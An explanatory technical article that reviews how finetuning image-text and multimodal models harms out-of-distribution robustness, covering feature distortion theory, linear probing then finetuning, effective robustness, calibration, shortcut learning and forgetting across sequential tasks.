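# Out-of-distribution robustness of finetuned multimodal models, and multi-task training and regularisation as remedies

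## What finetuning changes and how robustness is measured

Finetuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset, to fit it to a particular use. A hospital might finetune a general image model on its own X-rays, and a robotics laboratory might finetune a model of images and text until it can steer a robot arm. The model usually gets better at the task in the new dataset, but it often gets worse at the same task when the inputs look different from that dataset, and it can lose other abilities. Researchers call the ability to keep performing well on inputs unlike the finetuning data out-of-distribution robustness.

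In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) finetuned a mid-sized version (ViT-B/16) of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They trained it for ten passes through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.8%, but mean accuracy on four related test sets, which show the same kinds of object in other styles or settings, fell from 59.5% to 57.1%. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 39.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, but rose from 61.9% to 72.6% on ImageNet-V2, a close remake of the original test set. The ImageNet-A figure had a standard deviation of about a third of a point across three training runs, so variation between runs does not explain the drop of nearly eleven points. Several remedies in the same comparison achieved a mean across the four sets above the original model's 59.5%, so finetuning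 does not have to lower it.

Radford, Kim and colleagues first reported the effect in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. They fitted a linear classifier on the model's frozen image features, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on shifted test sets. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues trained the whole image network of the same large CLIP model. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while mean accuracy over five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their linear classifier alone reached 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on the shifted sets, so training the rest of the network added one point on ImageNet but lowered the mean on the shifted sets by four.

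### Contrastive image-text models

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, its features or embedding, and CLIP's training pushes the embeddings of an image and its caption towards each other. Each training step takes a batch of image-caption pairs from the web and compares every image in it with every caption. A batch of four pairs gives sixteen similarities, four to raise and twelve to lower. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to it. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ for a temperature that sets how sharply the model distinguishes near misses. The loss for image i is then

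−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ].

A second, symmetric term measures the error in matching each caption to its image, and training minimises the average of the two terms. The loss is called "contrastive" because it compares each true pair with the false ones.

A model with this training can classify images without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the text encoder embeds the captions. The model predicts the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. A model used this way, without finetuning for the task, is called a zero-shot model.

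The caption embeddings are combined into a matrix that serves as the classifier's head, the last layer, which turns features into a prediction. Wortsman and colleagues started their finetuning from this head. Training on labelled photographs can then adjust the head alone or the head and the image encoder together. Direct finetuning adjusts both, with nothing added to keep the model near its starting point.

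### Multimodal language models and robot policies

A multimodal language model often takes its image encoder from a model like CLIP. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces a feature vector for each one. A small network, the projector, converts those vectors to the size of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes image vectors and words as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers commonly train the projector first, on captioned images, and then train it together with the language model on questions and instructions about images. Later finetuning can change the encoder, the projector or the language model, and it can harm performance on text-only tasks as well as visual ones. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested only CLIP-style encoders, so the *TRACER* figures do not establish how large this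 damage is in multimodal language models.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a multimodal language model adapted to control a robot. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs a movement. One design divides each dimension of the movement (the position of the hand, its rotation, the opening of the gripper) into small intervals and gives each interval its own token, so the model produces actions the same way it produces words. Other designs add a separate network that outputs continuous motions. The finetuning data are demonstrations on real or simulated robots, and they cover far fewer objects, rooms and phrasings than the web data used in pretraining.

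### What finetuning can harm

Inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the finetuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The terms do not describe how difficult an input is. Wortsman and colleagues instead use "reference distribution" and "shifted distribution", because a zero-shot CLIP model was never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not really in distribution for it. ID and OOD are clear enough for comparing one model before and after finetuning, as long as both terms refer to the finetuning data.

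The losses on ImageNet-A occur on the same task with shifted inputs. The model still has to name the object, and only the pictures have changed.

Finetuning can also destroy a model's ability to do other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a small demonstration, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues trained a miniature image-text model on handwritten digits with captions such as "the digit 7", until it recognised 96.8% of them. They then finetuned its image encoder on coloured digits, in which 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 were blue. The model reached 98.5% on the new, colour-based task, but its accuracy on the original digits fell to 59.0% because it had come to rely on colour, an easy cue, at the expense of shape.

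*TRACER* treats a fall in OOD accuracy as the main measurable symptom of forgetting. This is reasonable for CLIP finetuned on ImageNet, where the same change in the features may cause both, but measuring one does not replace measuring the other. For example, testing a model on paintings of ImageNet objects does not show whether it can still read a street sign or count the people in a photograph.

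Developers train many multimodal language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A finetuning set of medical scans contains no such requests, so the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them. The model could keep its accuracy on every visual test and still comply more often. Evaluators therefore have to measure conduct directly, for example by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses.

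### Natural shift and the five ImageNet test sets

Natural shifts are differences in lighting, place, artistic style or collection method between images that nobody has altered. Synthetic shifts come from processing the images, such as by adding blur or noise. They include adversarial examples, which an attacker computes to cause a mistake. Robustness here means robustness to natural shifts. Adversarial attacks are a different problem because the attacker adapts to the defence.

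The distinction between natural and artificial shift matters particularly for CLIP. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, scored published classifiers on how well they keep their ImageNet accuracy under shift, with 90 as the threshold for a robust model. A large CLIP model and a conventional ResNet-34 had similar ImageNet accuracy (75.5% and 73.3%), but under natural shift CLIP scored 93.8 and the ResNet 42.3. Under artificial shift the gap narrowed to 67.6 against 47.1, and no model in the comparison met the threshold.

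Researchers disagree somewhat about where this advantage comes from. Feuer and colleagues list contrastive training on images and text among the properties that all their robust models shared. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without captions on the same images. The captions added no robustness, and the diversity of the images accounted for nearly all of it. This comparison is stronger evidence on this point, because the published models combined the contrastive objective with a huge dataset, which makes their effects hard to separate. If CLIP's robustness came from varied data, long finetuning on one narrower dataset is likely to reduce it.

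Most work on CLIP finetuning measures natural shift with the same five test sets. All five lie outside the finetuning data, but not necessarily outside the web data used for pretraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after direct finetuning on ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents | ViT-B/16, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | ViT-L/14, Wortsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 68.3 → 82.8 | 76.6 → 86.2 |
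| ImageNet-V2 | A reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs | 61.9 → 72.6 | 70.5 → 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 77.7 → 68.5 | 89.0 → 79.8 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 50.0 → 39.2 | 77.7 → 65.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs | 48.3 → 48.0 | 60.9 → 57.9 |
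| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap ImageNet's | 54.2 → no figure | 69.1 → 63.3 |

ImageNet-V2 is the only shifted set on which either model gains accuracy, and it is also the one most like the finetuning data. Accuracy falls by nine to twelve points on the renditions and on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. For the smaller model, the change on sketches is about as large as the variation between training runs. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for adversarial, but its photographs are unaltered and were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. That network was trained on ImageNet, so the set may be especially hard for models that learn ImageNet's shortcuts, including a finetuned CLIP.

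### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted set mixes two things, because a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed a way to separate them in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary models on the standard test set against their accuracy on a shifted one. After a logarithmic rescaling of the axes the points fell close to a straight line. The line gives a function β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and the effective robustness ρ of a model f is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

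ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Here Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference data, in this case ImageNet. In OpenAI's announcement of *CLIP*, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and a zero-shot CLIP model both score 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNet scores 64.3% and CLIP scores 70.1%. If the ResNet sits exactly on the line, CLIP's effective robustness on that shift is 70.1 − 64.3 = 5.8 points.

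Effective robustness can fall even when ImageNet-V2 accuracy rises. Finetuning raises a model's ImageNet accuracy, and β rises with it, so the model keeps its effective robustness only if its shifted accuracy rises at least as much as β. In the *TRACER* experiment, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy widened from 6.4 to 10.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues likewise found that standard finetuning lowers CLIP's effective robustness below that of the zero-shot model.

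A weak classifier can have high effective robustness and still be wrong most of the time, because it only has to beat a low predicted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy on the shifted data minus that of the model it came from. The same subtraction for direct finetuning in *TRACER* gives +10.6 points on ImageNet-V2 and −10.7 on ImageNet-A. The baseline for effective robustness also has to suit the shift, because on some shifts ordinary models follow a different trend, or the trend depends on their architecture.

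### Calibration error and KL divergence

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not how confident it is. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right (80%), a gap of 0.10, and 26 of the second group right (65%), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

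Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 does well by this measure. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report an ECE of 0.057 on ImageNet and an average of 0.074 over the five shifted sets. They give no ECE for direct finetuning, but two other finetuning recipes in their comparison stayed near 0.06 on ImageNet and reached 0.147 and 0.184 under shift. Checking calibration only on ID data would not have revealed the higher error under shift.

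KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same set of answers. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) ),

which is zero when they are identical and grows as Q gives little probability to answers that P considers likely. Say the pretrained model looks at a yellow object and gives lemon 0.7, orange 0.2 and tennis ball 0.1. After finetuning the figures are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms the divergence of the finetuned distribution Q from the pretrained P is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05), or about 0.17. The order matters: with P and Q swapped the result is about 0.12.

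Both models answer "lemon", so accuracy does not change, but the divergence captures how little probability the second model now gives to other answers. Computing the divergence requires only the two models' outputs, not correct labels, so it is practical as a training penalty as well as a measurement. It does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A finetuned model has to depart from the pretrained one on the task it is learning, and a large divergence there may be what the developer wanted.

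## How finetuning distorts pretrained features

Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP was more accurate on shifted images when they trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features than when they finetuned its whole image network on the same photographs. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) traced losses of this kind to the way the encoder and the head change together. Their feature distortion theory compares linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the head, with full finetuning, which trains both at once, usually starting from a head with random weights.

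### A linear model of finetuning

The theory replaces the deep network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx, where the input x is a list of d numbers. The encoder is a matrix B that turns x into k features, and the head is a vector v that weights those features to produce a prediction. B comes from pretraining, while v starts at zero or random values.

Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and put their labels in a vector Y. The training loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

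2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Because of the final factor X, every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Gradient descent can therefore change B only along directions that the training inputs span. If u is a direction perpendicular to all of them, then Xu = 0, and finetuning leaves the features Bu unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change distortion. Scaling all the features by the same factor would do no harm, because the head could compensate by rescaling its weights.

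The head trains only on the features that finetuning is changing, so its final weights give correct answers for the changed features. The features of inputs outside the training span have not changed, so the same weights give wrong answers for those inputs.

### The example in two dimensions

Suppose a pretrained encoder has a single feature, b = (0.6, 0.8), and the true rule is w = (1.2, 1.6). Since w = 2b, the encoder fits the task exactly when the head is v = 2. The finetuning data consist of one input, (1, 0), with the label 1.2, and the head starts at 0.

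Linear probing solves 0.6v = 1.2, which gives v = 2. This value is correct for every input, including (0, 1), where the prediction is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

Full finetuning can change v and b₁, the first component of the feature. The second component stays at 0.8, because the training input is zero there. In the limit of very small steps, which is called gradient flow, the two quantities change at the rates

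dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1.2)b₁ and db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1.2)v.

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same expression, so v² and b₁² grow equally fast. Therefore v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −0.36. Training ends when vb₁ = 1.2, so v ≈ 1.02 and b₁ ≈ 1.18.

| | v | b₁ | Prediction on (1, 0), truth 1.2 | Prediction on (0, 1), truth 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
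| During full finetuning | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Later in full finetuning | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| End of full finetuning | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| Linear probing | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

Finetuning gets the training answer right by nearly doubling b₁ and raising v only half as far as it should. On (0, 1) the feature is still 0.8, and the prediction is about half the true value. Early stopping does not help, because v and the prediction on (0, 1) both rise steadily during finetuning, and stopping sooner makes the predictions on both inputs worse.

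Starting from a better head reduces the error. If v starts at 1, halfway to the correct value, the same calculation ends near v = 1.25 and b₁ = 0.96, and the prediction on (0, 1) improves to 1.00. If v starts at 2, the training error is already zero, so the parameters don't change.

### The general result and its assumptions

The theorem behind this example assumes that one set of features works for both the finetuning data and the shifted data, and that the pretrained encoder is close to those features. It also assumes a large shift, meaning that shifted inputs have components outside the span of the training inputs. The number of input dimensions must exceed the dimension of that span by more than the number of features. Kumar and colleagues have in mind about 10,000 input dimensions, a training span of 5,000 dimensions and 100 features.

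Under these conditions the error of full finetuning on shifted data, L, satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · ( (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε )

at every moment of training. Here σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and c measures how far the pretrained features extend outside the training span. The distance of the starting head from the correct one is φ, and ε is the error of the pretrained encoder. With a perfect encoder and a random head the right side is positive, so some error always remains. With a poor encoder it can be negative, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

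The proof shows that if the head starts far from the correct one, full finetuning leaves errors either inside or outside the training span, whatever the stopping time. Features outside the span do not change, so the model can do well there only if its head gets close to the correct one, which requires a large change in the head. But in full finetuning a conserved quantity, the general form of v² − b₁² above, links the head to the encoder, so a large change in the head brings a large change in the features inside the span. The correct head then gives wrong answers on those features.

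Linear probing avoids the dilemma by leaving the features unchanged. As the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to full finetuning's goes to zero. Full finetuning does better on the finetuning distribution. If the pretrained features are even slightly wrong, no head can fit the data exactly except in special cases, while full finetuning can correct the features and fit the data perfectly.

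### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifted datasets. Some of their encoders came from CLIP and others from MoCo, a method that pretrains on unlabelled images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted data.

| Finetuning data → shifted data | Pretrained encoder | Full finetuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close remake | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
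| ImageNet → ImageNet-V2, a close remake | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, the same kinds of object from another collection | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 categories | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 animals | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet Sketch | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 |
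| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 |

On average, full finetuning was about two points better than linear probing in distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) and seven points worse under shift (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts and worse on the two close remakes of the original test sets, as the theory predicts for small shifts. The gap under shift was 18 to 24 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and DomainNet, but averaged little more than one point on the other seven datasets. All three large gaps involve CLIP, which is the model most likely to have the good features that the theory assumes, because its pretraining data are varied.

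The result reversed when Kumar and colleagues deliberately used weaker features. They replaced MoCo-v2 with an older checkpoint that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet. Full finetuning then reached 71% accuracy on Living-17's out-of-distribution animal images, compared with 66% for linear probing.

They also tested the best case for early stopping by choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data. Full finetuning rose to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing selected the same way. This put full finetuning ahead only on the satellite images (40.2% against 37.1%), where runs varied by about three points.

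Kumar and colleagues tested the theory more directly by measuring the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The ID features moved further in nine of ten such comparisons, across five datasets and two training methods, with the satellite images again the exception. The theory predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. In the linear model, features perpendicular to the training data do not move at all, whereas the shifted features on Living-17 moved almost 90% as far as the ID features. Photographs of new animals overlap heavily with those of the old ones, so the linear model can describe at most part of what happens in a deep network.

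### Linear probing, then finetuning

If the distortion starts with a bad head, an obvious remedy is to train the head first. Linear probing then finetuning (LP-FT) does this on frozen features, then trains the whole network from that point. In the two-dimensional example, linear probing gives v = 2, and finetuning from there changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same holds in the general linear model when the pretrained features are perfect, but they had no such guarantee for imperfect features.

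In their experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy in distribution and 68.9% under shift, better than linear probing or full finetuning alone. On Living-17, it moved the features about a twentieth as far as full finetuning did. Better in-distribution accuracy does not fully explain the gain under shift, since at checkpoints where both methods scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT reached 90.2% on STL and full finetuning 81.8%. Extra computation does not explain it either. On ImageNet, the two stages of LP-FT together ran for as many epochs as full finetuning alone.

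Full finetuning beat LP-FT on the satellite images from North America, by 56.5% to 51.8%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were too weak for that task, which would put a method that barely changes them at a disadvantage. On Living-17 with a CLIP vision transformer, whose pretrained features are strong, LP-FT scored 86.1% under shift, which beat full finetuning (81.5%) but not linear probing (87.6%).

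Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the explanation to Transformers. Their tool, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), approximates a network by its first-order response to small changes in its weights. In this approximation, the change in the features of an input x is

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V the starting head and δᵢ the error on training example i. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step on xᵢ moves the features of x. Linear probing shrinks the errors δᵢ before finetuning begins, which is the effect that Kumar and colleagues described.

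Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing also makes the head's weights much larger. Larger weights amplify the effect of feature changes on the network's outputs, so finetuning can correct the outputs while changing the features less. Their experiments on text classification agreed with this, but the large weights also made the models' confidence less reliable. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, corrected that.

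LP-FT offers less protection when a task needs a feature the model did not learn in pretraining. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small nonlinear network in which each hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs. In their simulation, the target was a sum of 21 such units, and the network started with 20 of them correct. Linear probing cannot produce the missing unit, so it gives the other 20 slightly wrong output weights that partly compensate for it. When full finetuning starts to learn the 21st unit, it has to readjust those weights, and this changes the pretrained units too.

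Test error under LP-FT was low at first and then rose. LP-FT eventually damaged the pretrained features about as much as full finetuning did, as measured by refitting the output weights on the original task. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT "only delays" the distortion. Training the output weights much faster than the hidden ones kept the features almost intact but took many more epochs. Kumar and colleagues had tried a milder version on Living-17, with a learning rate ten times higher for the head, and got 80.4% accuracy under shift, against 82.6% for LP-FT. Both findings can hold if Living-17 needs few new features. The simulation also drew its test inputs from the training distribution, so it measured lost features rather than accuracy under shift.

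### Tests of the theory in multimodal models

The tangent kernel formula suggests why finetuning a deep network changes the features of shifted inputs. In a linear encoder, the kernel is proportional to the inner product x·xᵢ, which is zero for perpendicular inputs. In a deep network, the kernel can be nonzero even for perpendicular inputs, so training on photographs can substantially change the features of drawings.

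Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, finetuned CLIP vision transformers on DomainNet's photographs and measured feature movement in the same way as Kumar and colleagues. Features moved further on the shifted images than on the photographs, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% on photographs but fell from 56.9% to 50.6% on sketches, so robustness declined without the predicted pattern of feature movement. Nam and colleagues note that the theory's assumptions of a linear network and of shifted data perpendicular to the training data may not hold in practice.

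Their models also started from a different head, made of CLIP's caption embeddings, whereas Kumar and colleagues started full finetuning from a random one. Both groups finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and reached similar ID accuracy, 81.7% with the random head and 82.8% with the caption head. Accuracy under shift was higher with the caption head, at 68.5% against 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 39.2% against 27.8% on ImageNet-A. These differences are in the direction expected from the theory, but the groups also used different learning rates, which may have contributed, since Nam and colleagues found that higher rates reduced accuracy under shift more. The starting head can explain only part of the loss, because zero-shot CLIP scored 52.1% on ImageNet-A in the same tests, about 13 points more than the model finetuned from the caption head.

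A linear analysis by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues helps narrow down where that loss could arise. They kept CLIP's text encoder frozen, so the target for each image stayed fixed. Finetuning then overwrote the image encoder's weights inside the span of the training inputs and preserved them outside it. An input wholly outside the span would keep its old features and prediction. In such a model, the loss must therefore come from inputs that lie partly inside the span, whose features mix new and old.

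Nam and colleagues instead studied the link between images and text. They computed how much finetuning changed CLIP's similarity scores between a set of images and 10,000 random strings of text. Across several finetuning methods, a larger mean squared change was associated with a lower ratio of accuracy on shifted data to in-distribution accuracy. But nearly all of these methods work by keeping the model near its starting point, which would probably shrink any measure of change, so the correlation does not establish that changes in the link between images and text lower the ratio.

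Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) provide stronger evidence for a weakened link in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They tested CLIP-type models throughout finetuning instead of only at the end. They finetuned the models on photographs of 200 bird species and tested whether they could match pictures of other species to descriptions that gave details such as colours and markings but omitted the name. For one large model trained only on species names, accuracy on this test rose from a pretrained level of about 13.9% to peaks of roughly 15.6% to 17.7%. The gain had essentially disappeared by the checkpoint with the best species-name accuracy.

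After the decline in one closely examined run, the image features still separated the classes well. Their similarity to the correct description had even increased, but their similarity to a competing wrong description had increased more. Comparing the features with text therefore no longer recovered the class information they still held. This differs from losing the features themselves, and a test that uses only the image encoder would miss it.

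Their curves also qualify the result on early stopping. In one of their training conditions, performance on unfamiliar birds peaked around epoch 20, while species-name accuracy on the training species peaked at epoch 60, so stopping earlier would have helped with unfamiliar birds. Kumar and colleagues showed that no stopping point lets full finetuning match linear probing under the theory's assumptions, but this doesn't mean that all stopping points are equally bad.

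In multimodal language models, the projector between the image encoder and the language model can also fail, even when the pretrained features are not distorted. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models whose image encoder and language model can each recognise a zebra. The combined model still fails on zebras if the projector's training data contained no zebra images with text. The projector can act as a lookup table for the concepts in its training data without capturing any structure that the image encoder and language model share. This test required an image encoder trained only on images, because CLIP's features already reflect training on language.

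Finetuning can damage features in large multimodal models too. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) probed the internal representations of robot policies and found that plain finetuning on actions degraded their visual features. This result supports the broad claim that finetuning can harm useful features, but does not show that the linear mechanism is responsible. The linear argument is still used to guide practice. *FACT* (2026), a framework for choosing which examples to finetune on, uses it to justify preferring linear probing, but acknowledges that the argument is a simplification and tests the choice on deep networks.

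### Shortcuts in the finetuning data

Finetuning can distort features even when the data are correct and teach the right rule. A model can also lose robustness because its finetuning data support a wrong rule, or shortcut, such as classifying an image by its background instead of the object. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines the spurious correlations behind such shortcuts as features that are predictive in the training distribution but unreliable under shift. The coloured digits in the experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues taught a shortcut of this kind.

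In the training images of Skewed-CelebA, a set of face photographs, all the women are blonde and none of the men are. A model trained to tell men from women can therefore score perfectly in training by looking only at hair colour. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that conventionally trained models did focus on hair colour. Adding language guidance during training improved classification by 22% for blonde men and 70% for non-blonde women. These experiments concern supervised vision training in general, so they show how a skewed dataset teaches a shortcut, but not how often this happens when a multimodal model is finetuned.

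Freezing the encoder does not reliably prevent this. If the pretrained features already contain hair colour, a linear head can learn to rely on it without changing any features. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, although it handled ambiguous words and text inside images much worse. However, a shortcut that sits mainly in the head is relatively easy to repair. Tomihari and Sato point to earlier work that proposed retraining only the last layer to make such models more robust. This repair needs data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label, which a narrow finetuning set may not provide.

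Captions can contain shortcuts as well. Onda and colleagues finetuned six CLIP-type models on ImageNet with captions that gave the object's name and visible attributes. Median accuracy at matching images to such captions rose from 74.1% to 86.0%, but with the names removed it fell from 29.9% to 28.1%. The models had improved on the full captions without learning to use the attributes better.

A different training procedure processed names and attributes separately and left out the name's contribution half the time, so the model could not always rely on the easier cue. This greatly raised accuracy without names, to 44.6%. Accuracy with the class name alone was 84.7%, about one point below the 85.8% achieved by training on the ordinary captions.

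For one bird model, they also swapped parts of the caption to see which mattered. A wrong name reduced accuracy by 73 to 91 points, while wrong attributes reduced it by about 1 to 11. The pretrained model already depended on names, so keeping the finetuned model close to its pretrained state would have preserved this weakness.

Developers can also finetune a model to reduce its use of shortcuts. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for vision transformers by steering them to base decisions on meaningful parts of the object. For multimodal language models, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images and found that even the strongest of 15 models often relied on them. Finetuning on synthetic examples improved results on patterns absent from the training data, but lowered overall performance. When a model stops using a cue that is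 usually right, it loses accuracy on ordinary examples unless it has learned something better.

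## What multimodal language models forget, and why the training signal matters

A CLIP classifier damaged by finetuning still returns one of the class labels, but it is wrong more often. A multimodal language model writes its answers, so it can also fail by answering in the wrong form. For example, after finetuning on counting, it may describe a photograph of boots by stating how many there are. Evaluators mostly look for damage by testing the model on benchmarks unrelated to the finetuning task. A lower score alone does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge, writes answers that the scoring program rejects, or makes less use of the image.

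### Five tasks in a row

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, finetuned multimodal language models on five tasks in a row and tested them on eight other benchmarks after each task. These held-out benchmarks cover diagrams, charts, scanned documents, infographics, everyday scenes and school science, and two are broad collections. The main model was LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. They trained it on each dataset once, without examples from earlier tasks. The table gives percentage scores for training the whole model.

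| Task, in order of training | Training examples | Form of the answer | Score on the task, original model → after training on it | Held-out average afterwards (76.4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming bird species | 5,994 | A letter from a list of options | 53.7 → 90.7 | 76.5 |
| Counting objects | 36,140 | A number | 52.4 → 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Medical questions (PathVQA) | 19,654 | Yes, no or a medical term | 36.3 → 63.6 | 73.9 |
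| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 34,602 | The text | 76.0 → 79.6 | 74.1 |
| Reading clocks | 11,520 | Hours and minutes | 1.1 → 46.9 | 65.5 |

Training on counting lowered the held-out average by 13.8 points, and then training on medical questions restored 11.2 of them. Chart accuracy, for instance, fell from 80.3% to 63.8% and then recovered to 77.9%, although the medical data contain no charts. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rebound in a different task order, when they trained on the bird task after counting.

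How much a model learned was a poor predictor of how much it forgot. When each task started from the original model, training on the bird task raised accuracy on that task by 37 points without lowering the held-out average, while training on counting raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered the held-out average by 9. One possible reason is that several of the held-out benchmarks, like the bird task, are answered with a letter.

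The last task strongly affects the final score. In the order above, the whole model ended 10.9 points below its starting average, but the mean loss over three different orders was 27.4 points. One of the other orders ended with counting, so no later task could undo its effect.

### Answers in the wrong format

Zhu and colleagues proposed that much of this loss is a shift in the output distribution, the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Every answer in the counting data states a number, so a model can lower its training loss partly by making number tokens more likely regardless of the request, without getting better at counting.

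To test this, they had the model caption 100 images at several points during training on counting. At each position in a caption they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens. If C is the set of number tokens, the number bias of a caption with n tokens is

(1/n) Σⱼ max over v in C of p(v | tokens before j, image),

which they averaged over the images. The bias rose sharply when they trained the full language model, and held-out accuracy fell. Across checkpoints and training methods, the rank correlation between number bias and held-out accuracy was −0.84. After the medical questions, whose answers are more varied, the bias dropped again as accuracy recovered.

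The captions show the same cycle. The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles". When only its MLP layers were trained, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange" after the counting task, and then "Knit boots with white and orange trim" after the medical questions. The model recognised the boots and their colours each time.

Scores far below chance in a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, also point to a format problem. Its accuracy on birds was 93.5% after it trained on them, but fell to 0.2% after it trained on counting. The test offers 32 options, so random guessing would score about 3%, and a model that scores 0.2% can hardly be choosing from the list. Accuracy returned to 92.6% after the model trained on medical questions and text in photographs, without more training on birds. Over the same period, the held-out average fell from 70.0% to 15.3%,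 then rose to 71.5%.

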